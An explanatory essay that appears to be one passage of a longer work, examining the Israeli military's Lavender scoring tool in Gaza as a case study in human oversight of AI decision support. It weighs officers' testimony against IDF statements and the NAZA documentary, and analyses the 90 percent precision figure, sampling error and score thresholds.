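# Lavender as a case study in human oversight of AI

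## What officers reported about Lavender and what the Israeli military says

Lavender is a data tool that Israeli military intelligence has used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Intelligence officers who worked with it said that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that a high score made a person a candidate for an air strike. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirms that Lavender exists but describes it as a database that helps analysts organise intelligence. People approved the strikes, and neither the officers nor the IDF claims that the tool ordered them by itself. The dispute is over how closely anyone examined a name before approving it.

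Software of this type is called a decision-support system. It informs or recommends a decision that formally belongs to a person. As the officers describe it, Lavender worked under approval-based oversight, in which a system proposes and nothing happens until a person approves. Each proposed name or action is a nomination, and the human check is the person's examination of a nomination before approving it. The approval alone doesn't show how thorough the check was, because the record looks the same whether the person spent a day with the evidence or glanced at a screen.

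The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 Palestinian dead in the first six weeks, the period covered by most of the testimony about Lavender. By September 2026 the toll had passed 70,000, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*.

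Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender and three other tools that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Lavender rated people by their suspected ties to armed groups, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) produced lists of buildings to attack. "Where's Daddy?" purported to determine when a target was at a particular location, so that the military could attack there. The fourth tool tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza.

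### The process that six officers described

Most of what the public knows about how Lavender was used comes from one investigation, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its partner outlet Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. All six are anonymous, but Abraham refers to some by an initial: B., a senior officer who used Lavender; A., who served in a target operation room; and C., who worked with several automated programs.

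"Incrimination" is the Israeli military's term for establishing that a person is a militant whom it may attack. The officers told Abraham that this was slower in earlier wars. To incriminate one man, staff had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and learn in real time when he was at home. The army reserved strikes on homes for senior commanders, because bombing a man in his house often meant killing his family too. The list had a few dozen names, so staff could work through it one at a time.

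According to the officers, the army decided after 7 October to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a "human target", whatever his rank. That raised the number of people to incriminate from dozens to tens of thousands. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the army did not know who they were.

Lavender was designed to find them. Its developers gave it data on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, and the software identified characteristics those people shared. It then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and used the results to calculate the score. Abraham took examples of such characteristics from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, wrote under a pen name.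 The commander does not mention Lavender but describes a "target machine" much like it. The book suggests treating it as a warning sign if someone is in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, gets a new mobile phone every few months or changes address frequently.

People whose scores passed a cut-off were added to a list of nominations. Four of the six officers said the list had about 37,000 names, most of them supposed junior militants. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed constantly, depending on where the army set the cut-off.

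For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary aid. Then, according to the officers, the army gave sweeping permission to adopt its lists, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the tool right about 90 percent of the time. From then on, a high score was enough to incriminate a junior suspect. Officers did not have to find out why the software had picked a name or look at the raw intelligence behind it, and the human check took about 20 seconds, enough to confirm that the person was a man. An officer who defended the practice argued that only a senior commander justified an intelligence officer's time.

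Approved names then went into tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when the person entered the family home. A targeting officer marked the house for bombing, subject to a limit on how many civilians the army was willing to kill along with the target, and the air force struck, usually at night. In the first two weeks of the war, the tracking lists held several thousand people, whom the army had selected because they belonged to Hamas's special forces, were its anti-tank operatives, or had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One officer said that everyone Lavender marked was added to the lists a few weeks later, around the time ground brigades entered Gaza.

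If the sequence is accurate, there was only one point at which anyone might ask whether a man was a militant. The later steps dealt with where he was, which bomb to use and who else would die. The officers told Abraham that if Lavender marked a civilian man by mistake, no later mechanism existed to detect it. Retellings tend to omit that this claim covers suspected junior militants, not commanders, and applies to the early stages of the war. The officers did not describe how the army incriminated people in 2025.

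### The military's account

The military denied the story as soon as Abraham published it and has hardly changed its position since. In a reply to The Guardian in April 2024, the IDF wrote that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database", used to cross-reference intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said that it has no AI that picks out militants or tries to "predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that its directives require analysts to make independent examinations and verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

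The military published a longer statement in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" that connects data points about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. The military says nobody may identify a person as a legitimate target solely because he appears in the database. It says the tool directs analysts to material likely to be relevant to research already under way, which makes their analysis more precise and errors less likely.

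According to the June statement, a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, binding on every intelligence officer, requires a trained and authorised analyst to identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification. The decision to strike belongs to an operational commander, who receives the intelligence along with legal, operational and humanitarian advice and must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The military therefore describes three human decisions, whereas the officers described what was in practice one short look at the name and a count of civilians.

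Shoshani, a military spokesman, repeated on social media the claim that Lavender is a database and not a target list, and described the database as an aid to human analysis. UPI (2024) remarked that the distinction was unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target and a database of purported Hamas members therefore amounts to a list of potential targets. The distinction holds if someone investigates each suspect before the military acts against him, in the way that a police database of suspects differs from a list of convicts. But whether such investigations take place is in dispute.

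The military's most frequent denial, that AI does not select targets on its own, rebuts a claim about autonomous weapons that some coverage made. But it too is consistent with what the six officers described, since all of them said people were involved. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally identified a target, and the software was not the sole basis for the decision, because the officer also confirmed that the person was male. In the two texts, only the requirement of an *independent examination* contradicts the officers, and the military presents it mainly as something its directives demand. Neither text gives figures for how long an examination lasted in October 2023, how many names each analyst handled or how many they rejected.

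### Rules, practice and the points of real conflict

Several commentators concluded that the two sides were largely describing different things. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 essay for the international-law blog Opinio Juris, war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argued that the Israeli statements correctly describe what the tools' designers intended and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened to the tools "in the wild". He added that the accounts are close even on the basic function, since a database that automatically fills with people matching a set of attributes may be the same thing as a system that recommends people. He also noted that the military had not explicitly denied the officers' 20-second figure. He hypothesized that the military built Lavender before the war to make a targeting team's work easier, and that it became a box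 to tick under the shock of October 2023.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, similarly contrasts a human-centred process with reports of a cursory check lasting under a minute.

Elliott's essay drew a sharp reply in its comment section from a former military lawyer named Cox. Cox raised some points about doctrine, but the most relevant objection here was that Elliott had treated press reports as established fact, when their unnamed sources may not be unbiased or well informed. In Cox's view, the same background also fits an army that cares about the law of armed conflict and uses technology to comply with it. The objection is fair when applied to the hypothesis that the army began with good rules and then abandoned them under pressure. That hypothesis is consistent with both accounts, but this doesn't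 prove it.

The difference between rules and practice explains only some of the disagreement between the officers and the military. On at least two matters, their accounts cannot both be right, even on a generous reading.

One point of dispute is whether Israel had a system that estimates who is a militant. The military's April 2024 reply denies that any such system is in use, while the officers describe a score that estimates whether a person is one. Besides the officers' anonymous testimony, Abraham's evidence also includes footage and slides of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. Israeli media had covered the lecture at the time. The colonel said his unit's machine took in data on existing Hamas operatives, learned their features and rated other Palestinians by similarity. "We rank the results and determine the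 threshold," he told the audience. He said the machine was first used in the fighting of May 2021 and credited it with finding commanders of Hamas missile squads.

The colonel did not use the name Lavender, and he insisted that people make the decisions. The military might say that Lavender stores information while a separate program computes scores, though it does not make that distinction in either of its statements. Even so, the lecture is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the military tries to predict whether a person is a militant. The officers' account is better supported on this point than the military's.

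The accounts also conflict over what the army permitted. The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, superiors authorised staff to adopt Lavender's output without examining the reasons for it. The military says its regulations do not allow technology to make such determinations in place of people. Both accounts could be true if analysts had broken the directives on their own, but the officers described an authorised practice. Neither the directives nor any order authorising the practice is public.

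In January 2025, responding to a New York Times article about the first weeks of the war, the IDF said the fighting had "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations" and strikes on thousands of targets in a relatively short time. This is not an admission about Lavender, since the adjustments were meant to let forces on the ground respond. But it shows that some rules changed in October 2023, so a June 2024 summary of procedure may not describe how the army worked eight months earlier.

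A related dispute, about a later stage of the process, is whether the army set in advance how many civilian deaths it would allow in a strike on a junior militant.

### How good the evidence is

Some of the officers' claims have more support than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, and several said that confirming the target's sex was the only check the army required for junior suspects. The best-known number in the affair, 20 seconds per name, is B.'s estimate of the time he himself spent, and no other officer in the report gives a measurement. His estimate may well be typical, since listening for a man's voice cannot take long, but no one has timed a sample of officers at work.

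The officers do not seem to share a single agenda, which counts in their favour. B. defended the reliance on Lavender and trusted it more than he would have trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another officer thought that incriminating every junior militant wasted manpower in wartime. People who describe a practice as sensible have less reason to exaggerate it than people who want to expose it. The officers also accepted much of the military's case about Hamas, including that its tunnels run under hospitals and schools.

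Outsiders cannot check the sources' accounts, however. Fortune (2024) noted the day after publication that none of the sources were named and that it could not verify what they had said. Human Rights Watch reported in *Gaza: Israeli Military’s Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm* that it had not been possible to document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other information. One earlier report is consistent with the sources' accounts. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source told the news site Middle East Eye in 2023, months before Abraham's article, that it was "not feasible at all" for people to check each target that AI produced. That source is also anonymous, and nobody outside the two newsrooms can rule out that the same person later spoke to Abraham.

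Approval logs would settle most of the argument. Any computerised approval process can record, for each name, when an analyst opened the file, which intelligence he consulted, how long he took, and whether he accepted or rejected the nomination. No such logs are public. When The Guardian put a documentary about the officers online in December 2026, i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reported that the military had yet to say how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools.

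The closest thing to a figure for rejected targets comes from the Israeli news site Ynet. In *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, unnamed defence sources said that the approval stages had disqualified hundreds of potential targets and that any officer in the process could halt a strike. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Elliott cites, also say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers carefully analyse the tools' output. Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send machine-proposed targets back.

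The defence sources are anonymous, as the officers are, so their accounts deserve the same weight. They said reviewers rejected strikes because they expected too much harm to civilians or because hostages might be present. A reviewer can reject a strike for either reason without asking whether the man in the house is a militant, so these accounts don't quite address whether reviewers checked that. The "hundreds" of rejections also need to be compared with the number of targets that went through the same stages. Elliott relates that, by the Israeli Air Force's own announcements, there were about 3,600 in the first hundred hours of the air campaign alone.

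### *NAZA* and the argument over who saw what

In September 2026, *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, opened at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the military's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage, in particular the number of civilians planners expect a strike to kill. Over three years, the directors interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv, hiding the soldiers' faces and altering their voices. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters report from the premiere, Balmer (2026) wrote that the film challenges official accounts of the war by arguing that mass civilian deaths were a routine part of targeting decisions.

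The film *NAZA* is best regarded as a fuller presentation of the same body of reporting as the 2024 investigation. It has 24 witnesses to the investigation's six, but they add less evidence about Lavender than the number suggests. Abraham wrote the investigation and is a director of the film. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’*, an article for +972 Magazine, that they had already published some of the testimony in a series of investigative reports, almost as soon as they heard it. The Film Verdict, a trade publication, describes the film as based on investigations that +972, Local Call and The Guardian ran between 2023 and 2025. Since all the witnesses are anonymous, nobody outside the production can tell how many of the original six are among the 24. Independent confirmation would need different journalists who found different officers, or documents, or an inquiry with the power to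 summon people.

According to i24NEWS, The Guardian, which produced the film, says it checked the soldiers' testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and accounts from other confidential sources. The Israeli daily Maariv, in *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* ("After the IDF's response"), reports that The Guardian counts more than 100 sources behind the investigation. If the documents are what the newspaper says they are, they would be stronger evidence than any interview. For now, readers have only the newspaper's own description of how it checked the testimony, and the newspaper has a stake in the result.

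The IDF first responded on 11 September, objecting that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or whether they had served. Two weeks later, a military official made a more substantial objection in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official said targeting has seven stages: analysts gather intelligence, a separate intelligence officer verifies it, operations staff plan the strike, lawyers review the plan, a commander decides, staff check new information just before the attack, and another unit assesses the outcome. According to the official, the interviewees had all served in the first stage and had no access to the rest. An analyst might therefore see a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis, without knowing that planners later changed the weapon or the time.

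The military repeated the argument in a seven-point rebuttal on 1 October (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ynet, 2026). One point was that Lavender is "not a database of targets approved to strike".

Independent critics of the film have made the argument better than the military has. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, accepts that the witnesses may be truthful about everything they personally saw. He argues that 24 truthful people at their own screens cannot establish what the whole institution did, because an intelligence officer does not see the legal, strategic and humanitarian considerations that others weigh elsewhere. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, objects to Abraham's remark in an interview about intelligence officers who hear babies crying and "order another strike".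 Intelligence officers do not order strikes, and Zlochin sees in the remark a habit of presenting an early assessment as if it were the final decision.

The Guardian answered that the interviewees included people who worked in operations and in final authorisation. The directors say only that most of the 24 were intelligence officers. They argue that the film concerns orders, policies and patterns of operation, and that those who calculated the expected deaths and cleared the strikes are best placed to describe them. They defend the interviewees' anonymity by citing the risk of retaliation and the need to publish while the killing continued. The fear of retaliation is reasonable. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Israel's chief of staff has promised to examine legal action against those involved in the film, and that the prime minister has proposed revoking the citizenship of anyone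 who defames soldiers.

Two of the military's objections contradict each other. It said that it was impossible to verify whether these people served, but also that all of them served in the first of seven stages. The official who made the second claim acknowledged that the military had not yet seen the whole film. The argument that these people had only partial knowledge is still strong against some of the film's claims, because an analyst several steps away cannot know first-hand whether the army intended to kill civilians or what a commander weighed before authorising a strike.

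The objection is much weaker against the testimony about Lavender. Scoring, nominating and checking names are intelligence work, so if the interviewees served at the start of the process, they served where the human check took place, and B. was describing what he did himself. The objection still has some force because, in the seven-stage scheme, a separate intelligence officer verifies the analyst's material before it goes any further. If such an officer existed for junior targets in October 2023 and examined each name properly, B. could be right about spending 20 seconds on each target but wrong that nothing else stood between a mistaken nomination and a bomb. B. believed that once he had confirmed the target was a man, there was permission to strike, subject to the count of civilians. The military's procedure requires a further approval. On this point, more than any other in the controversy,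 even one page of logs would be more useful than many more interviews.

### What depends on the officers being right

The Israeli military acknowledges having a tool that draws an analyst's attention to particular people, and its defence rests on rules that require a person to examine and approve. It has published no evidence of how people applied those rules, so the public cannot tell whether the human check worked, whichever side is telling the truth. The phrase "a human makes the decision" does not settle the question, because it could describe a week of investigation or a 20-second look. RUSI, in a separate commentary on Israel's targeting AI, finds it beyond reasonable doubt that human operators knowingly generated, approved and ordered every strike. Even if that is correct, it does not show whether anybody examined the evidence that a particular man belonged to Hamas.

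Other conclusions depend on the six officers' accounts. They claim that a favourable accuracy test led the army to stop examining individual names, that the check shrank to a few seconds, that the army lowered the cut-off when it ran short of targets, and that superiors pressed for more. If the military is right and an analyst independently investigated each person, Lavender would be an ordinary case of software that helps people search. The 10 percent of wrong names in the sample would then reflect the quality of the leads that analysts received, and give very little information about whom the air force bombed.

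If the officers' account is true of even one of their teams during the weeks they describe, it shows that a formal approval step can remain after people have stopped doing the examination behind it. Estimating how many people died as a result would require knowing how common the practice was across the army and how often later stages caught errors, and six officers cannot supply that information.

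Abraham and Szor conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional and that the presence of a target in the house was often incidental, which the military categorically rejects. If they are right, the brief check was hardly a failure of oversight, because an organisation that does not mind killing the wrong person has no use for a reviewer who catches mistakes. The officers who spoke in 2024 mostly gave a less extreme account, in which people knew that some of the names were wrong and would have preferred them to be right, but judged that finding out which ones was not worth the time.

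## The 90 percent accuracy figure and the errors it left

The officers told Abraham that the army stopped examining junior suspects individually because a hand check of several hundred sampled names had found about 90 percent of them correct. From then on, they said, their superiors essentially asked them to treat a Lavender nomination as an order.

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which draws on the same six officers' testimony, adds that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters during the first weeks of the war. Tuning a tool before testing it is normal, but if staff had repeatedly adjusted it and retested it on the same names until the result was acceptable, the 90 percent figure would overstate its accuracy on new names. The officers did not say whether that happened, or whether anyone had set a pass mark in advance.

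No document supporting the figure is public, and the military's statement on Lavender gives no error rate. In that statement, the IDF says its data tools are never the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". Under that rule, no test result could replace examining each individual. The officers describe a different rule, and one who had used Lavender said that even when you did not know the machine was right about a man, you knew that "statistically it's fine".

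Staff had measured how often Lavender's list was right, but the army treated the 90 percent figure as if it settled whether each man on the list was a militant.

### What the staff measured

People use "90 percent accurate" for several quantities, which can differ greatly for the same tool. The definitions below follow Google's teaching material on machine learning. The right-hand column applies them to Lavender's list at its peak of 37,000 names, assuming 90 percent of those names were correct.

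| Measure | Definition | Lavender |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | militants on the list ÷ everyone on the list | 33,300 ÷ 37,000 = 90 percent |
| Recall | militants on the list ÷ all militants | unknown |
| False-positive rate | non-militants on the list ÷ all non-militants | 3,700 ÷ about 2.27 million = 0.16 percent |
| Accuracy | people classified correctly ÷ everyone classified | unknown |

Staff drew their sample from names that Lavender had already selected, so the 90 percent figure is its precision, the share of selected names that were correct. The other 10 percent is the aggregate error rate. Recall, the share of all militants that Lavender selected, is unknown because staff checked only selected names.

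Accuracy in the strict sense would be a poor measure of Lavender's performance, since few people in Gaza were militants. If there were 30,000 militants among 2.3 million residents, a tool that never identified anyone as a militant would be 98.7 percent accurate. If Lavender had been 90 percent accurate in that sense, it would have misclassified 230,000 people.

Legal scholars sometimes confuse these measures. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) defines the false positive rate as the rate at which a method wrongly classifies non-targets as targets, but its examples, such as two wrong names in every ten proposed, give the share of nominations that are wrong. For Lavender, that share is 10 percent and the false positive rate is 0.16 percent, so a reader who confuses them will be off by a factor of about sixty.

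Staff probably had to check names by hand because of how the software learned. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which the only labelled examples are a few confirmed militants and everyone else's status is unknown. This is an informed reconstruction, because Rehak relies on published accounts that do not explain how Lavender reached its results. If he is right, a score of 90 meant a strong resemblance to the confirmed militants, not necessarily a 90 percent chance of being one. The developers also could not have calculated an error rate from the training data alone, because it included no confirmed civilians.

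It is less clear what the checkers counted as a correct name. According to Abraham, the sample showed 90 percent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", an organisation that also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. One of the officers asked whether the term covered a man who helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or one who had left it. If the checkers counted such people as correct, fewer than 90 percent of the names in the sample belonged to members of the military wing.

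### How many people the errors represent

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. According to a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the reported error rate means the tool may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas.

The 90 percent figure comes from a sample, so chance affected it. Suppose staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives the usual formula for the margin of error at 95 percent confidence as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion found and n is the sample size. For this sample, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 3.4 percentage points. The interval runs from 86.6 to 93.4 percent, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names on a list of 37,000. The Wilson method, a more refined formula on the same page, gives about 2,600 to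 5,100. If staff had checked 900 names and found the same proportion correct, the simple formula would give a range of roughly 3,000 to 4,400.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that staff chose the names at random, that their verdicts were correct, and that the list they sampled had the same mix of names as the list of 37,000. The last assumption is doubtful, since 37,000 was a peak and the army changed the score threshold during the war.

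The size of Hamas's forces offers a rough check on the 90 percent figure. Before the war, according to The Guardian, the United States and Israel estimated that Hamas's military wing had about 25,000 to 30,000 members. If 90 percent of the names at the peak were correct, the list held 33,300 militants, which is 3,300 to 8,300 more than the entire estimated military wing. Fighters from Islamic Jihad, whom the tool was also meant to find, could account for some of the difference, and the estimates may have been too low. If these don't explain the gap, the list at its peak was less precise than the sample. If Gaza had 30,000 militants and the list included all of them, 81 percent of the names would have been correct and 7,000 would have been wrong. The estimates are too rough to establish this, but they suggest that 3,700 wrong names is more likely to be too low for the peak than too high.

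The same 3,700 errors are a small share of the whole population. Excluding the 33,300 correctly listed militants leaves nearly 2.27 million people, a few of whom would be militants the tool had missed. Lavender would have wrongly listed 0.16 percent of that group, or about one person in 610. An engineer could truthfully call this an excellent result. If the false-positive rate had been 1 percent, the list would have included about 22,700 non-militants. Even if the tool had also found 30,000 militants, more than four in ten names would have been wrong.

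*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reaches similar results for software that purports to detect criminals on surveillance cameras. It simulated mass screening with models that were 90, 95 or 99 percent accurate. Even at 99 percent, the models wrongly flagged between about 200 and 1,900 people, depending on the scenario. When almost everyone screened is innocent, a very small error rate still produces many innocent suspects.

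The 0.16 percent figure also depends on who is counted. Lavender rated most residents, and the army assumed that no women served in the military wings. Counting only men and boys, about half the population, doubles the rate to 0.33 percent.

The risk of being listed by mistake also varied from person to person. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. A militant's brother was therefore much more likely to be listed by mistake than the one-in-610 figure suggests, and a man with no such connection was less likely. If staff checked 300 names in the sample, they found about 30 wrong ones, which may have been enough to see which mistakes recurred and to set similar names aside for closer examination. None of the officers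 described anyone doing this.

Not every man on the list was bombed, and planners called off some strikes for reasons unrelated to the man's identity. B. said that "thousands of people" died in strikes on houses that his colleagues had marked, but nobody has published the number of listed men whom the air force attacked. The error rate among those men could have been higher or lower than 10 percent. The software tracked people until they came home, and a civilian who did not know he was on the list had less reason than a fighter to stay away. The men located at home may therefore have included a higher proportion of errors than the full list.

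The 10 percent error rate covers only the people named on the list, so it also leaves out civilians killed alongside them. A., who worked in a target operation room, gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten other people, usually women and children. If the army bombed that house and killed everyone, ten of the eleven dead would be civilians, even though the target was correctly identified. Even a list with no errors could therefore lead to strikes that mostly killed people who were not on it.

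### Sampling bullets and sampling people

Checking a sample and accepting the rest is a respectable method called acceptance sampling. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would leave none to shoot, but without any testing, the army might discover in battle that its bullets didn't work. An inspector can test a few bullets chosen at random from a lot and use the results to accept or reject the whole lot.

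According to NIST, sampling makes sense when testing destroys the item, or when inspecting every item would cost too much or take too long. Minitab's *What is acceptance sampling?*, a guide from a statistical software company, is more exact about cost, saying that testing has to be expensive compared with the cost of letting a defective item through.

Checking the intelligence on a suspect, unlike test-firing a bullet, doesn't destroy what is being checked, so the case for checking only a sample of names rests on saving time. One officer argued that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target" and that one accepts the margin of error and lives with it. An army that buys bullets pays for the testing and also suffers from the duds. In Gaza, the army saved its analysts' time, while the man on the list and his family were harmed by a mistake. Sampling could therefore seem worthwhile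 to the army even if the errors did enormous harm in total.

Harold Dodge, one of the statisticians who popularised the method, wrote in 1942 that inspection should be heavier when the characteristic being inspected is more important, and lighter when earlier inspections have shown good quality. The army reportedly relaxed its checks after a good result, in line with his point about quality, and reserved analysts' time for senior commanders. Reserving time this way judges importance by a person's value as a target, but correct identification matters just as much to a man taken for a junior militant.

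A sampling plan also applies only to the lot from which the sample came. NIST distinguishes such one-off decisions from quality control, which continues over the long run. According to the officers, the army accepted the tool itself, and therefore every list it would later produce. But conditions were changing. Lavender relied partly on phone data, and one officer pointed out that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, lose them or hand them to relatives. To know whether the lists were still 90 percent correct in November, the army would have had to keep drawing samples. The officers don't describe any continued sampling, and RUSI saw no indication that the military was correcting its models while they were in use. RUSI warned that without such feedback, a model repeats its errors and may get worse as conditions become less like those it learned from.

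Somebody also had to decide that 90 percent was good enough. Statistics can supply the estimate, but someone has to judge how much the errors matter before accepting one wrong name in ten on a list of people to kill. The officers do not say who made that judgment or what alternatives that person considered. Wolf argues that an army's first precaution should be to measure a targeting tool's error rate, because it can then work out how many civilians a further precaution would save. Halving the error rate saves many more people if two names in ten are wrong than if one in a hundred is. On this view, the army was right to measure, and an error rate of 10 percent gave it a strong reason to ask what closer examination would achieve, but by the officers' account it used the result to stop examining.

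Checking a larger sample would have given a more precise error rate, but it would not have helped an officer judge a particular name unless that name was in the sample. Suppose he knew that 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong and knew nothing else about any of them. He would have reason to approve all of them or none. To pick out the wrong names, he would need evidence specific to each man, such as who had been using a particular phone. The general permission removed the requirement to look at that evidence.

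### The senior officer's defence

B., the senior officer, had a serious argument for trusting the statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. He said that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October, and that "the machine did it coldly". Grieving people may see guilt where there is little evidence of it. People also get tired, and two of them may judge the same file differently. Software that applies the same criteria to every file does not have those faults, and staff can test it on a few hundred cases, which is harder to do with a soldier's judgment.

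The record of human targeting supports some of this. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations caused civilian casualties. In some, decision-makers deliberately accepted the deaths, but the vast majority resulted from human error, with people missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for combatants. Wolf also sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must produce more false positives than one that does not. The incident analysis shows that human error is a common cause of civilian deaths, but it can't be used to determine whether analysts are wrong about one name in five or one in fifty, because it leaves out the attacks in which people identified the target correctly.

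Even with software doing the scoring, people in the same state as B.'s soldier still decided whom to count as a militant, how high a score had to be and how many bystanders a strike could kill. An officer told The Guardian that the policy on civilian casualties was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge", and another called the mood in the army after the attack "painful and vindictive". If anger was the problem, a policy shaped by it could affect thousands of cases at once, far more than one angry analyst would handle. B.'s remark that the machine's coldness "made it easier" describes how the work felt and isn't evidence that it was more accurate.

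B.'s comparison of Lavender with a grieving soldier also leaves out the most relevant alternative. The army could have had analysts examine the names that Lavender produced, as its published rules require. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and analysts reject 60 of the wrong names and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 correct ones. The remaining list has 855 militants and 40 other people, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent, even though the analysts miss two in every five errors. Reviewers improve the precision of a list whenever they reject a larger share of the wrong names than of the correct ones, and grieving or tired people may well be able to do that.

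In the example, examining the 1,000 files removes 45 militants from the list and takes time that analysts could have spent on other work. Wolf describes both as real military considerations, since the same number of people process fewer targets when they have longer to review, and stricter standards let more actual targets escape. The officer who said there was no time to incriminate everyone was making this argument, which is more candid than B.'s. It does not depend on the software being better than people. Anyone who makes it accepts that some of the dead will be the wrong men and holds that finding out which ones is not worth the delay. Its strength depends on how much military benefit the army gained from killing junior militants quickly. B.'s colleagues disagreed about that, and one called these militants "garbage targets".

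The 90 percent figure is also hard to use as evidence that software is more reliable than people, because staff obtained it by checking names by hand. It measures how often Lavender agreed with human analysts who had looked at the individual case, so anyone who relies on it is already trusting that kind of examination. If the checkers were unreliable, the figure could be too high or too low. Had they made random mistakes on one name in twenty, Lavender's true precision would have been about 94 percent. But if they worked from the same intelligence as the software, they may have confirmed its mistakes, and the true precision would be below 90 percent. The second possibility is more worrying because Human Rights Watch found that Lavender and the three other tools it examined use faulty data and inexact approximations.

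A fair test of B.'s claim would need an error rate for human analysts, and none is public. The IDF says that its tools make analysts less prone to error, but it gives no figures for analysts working with or without them. Researchers have made such comparisons in other fields. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a method for comparing the decisions of people alone, people with an algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm alone. It applies the method to cash bail decisions that judges made with and without a risk score called the PSA. Following the score alone would probably have produced more false positives, meaning unnecessary cash bail, than the judges did, especially for non-white arrestees. The score and the judges mostly did not differ significantly in false negatives.

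The bail result shows that a statistical tool can be worse than the people it might replace, and that someone has to measure both to find out. It does not show that analysts would have outperformed Lavender, because judges in a courtroom work under different conditions from intelligence officers in the second week of a war. The Israeli army had most of what it needed for a basic comparison. It could have mixed names from Lavender with names that analysts had put forward by the older method, given them all to checkers who did not know the source of each name, and counted the errors in each group. A few hundred names from each source would have been enough to detect a large difference.

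Even if Lavender had won that comparison, it could still have led to far more mistaken nominations, because its list was so much longer. If analysts had been wrong about one man in five on a list of fifty, roughly the length of the lists in earlier wars, they would have made ten mistakes. Lavender's list, at half that error rate, had 3,700. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writes that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". Daniel's precedent is that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, they killed more people who were not the intended targets, because precision became an argument for using force more often. The article is a polemic, and the growth in deaths could have had other causes. Still, the officers describe something similar in 2023, when the army used a good test result to get through a list that would have taken analysts far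 longer by the old method.

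## The score threshold and the number of names

Lavender's list was hundreds of times longer than the lists of earlier wars because the software scored people before anyone had a reason to investigate them. Once nearly every resident of Gaza has a score, an army can add names just by lowering the threshold, the score above which the software nominates a person.

### From known militants to a score for everyone

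Lavender scored residents by how closely their characteristics, which engineers call "features", resembled those of people the army already regarded as militants. Each of those people was a training example, labelled "militant" on the basis of somebody's judgement.

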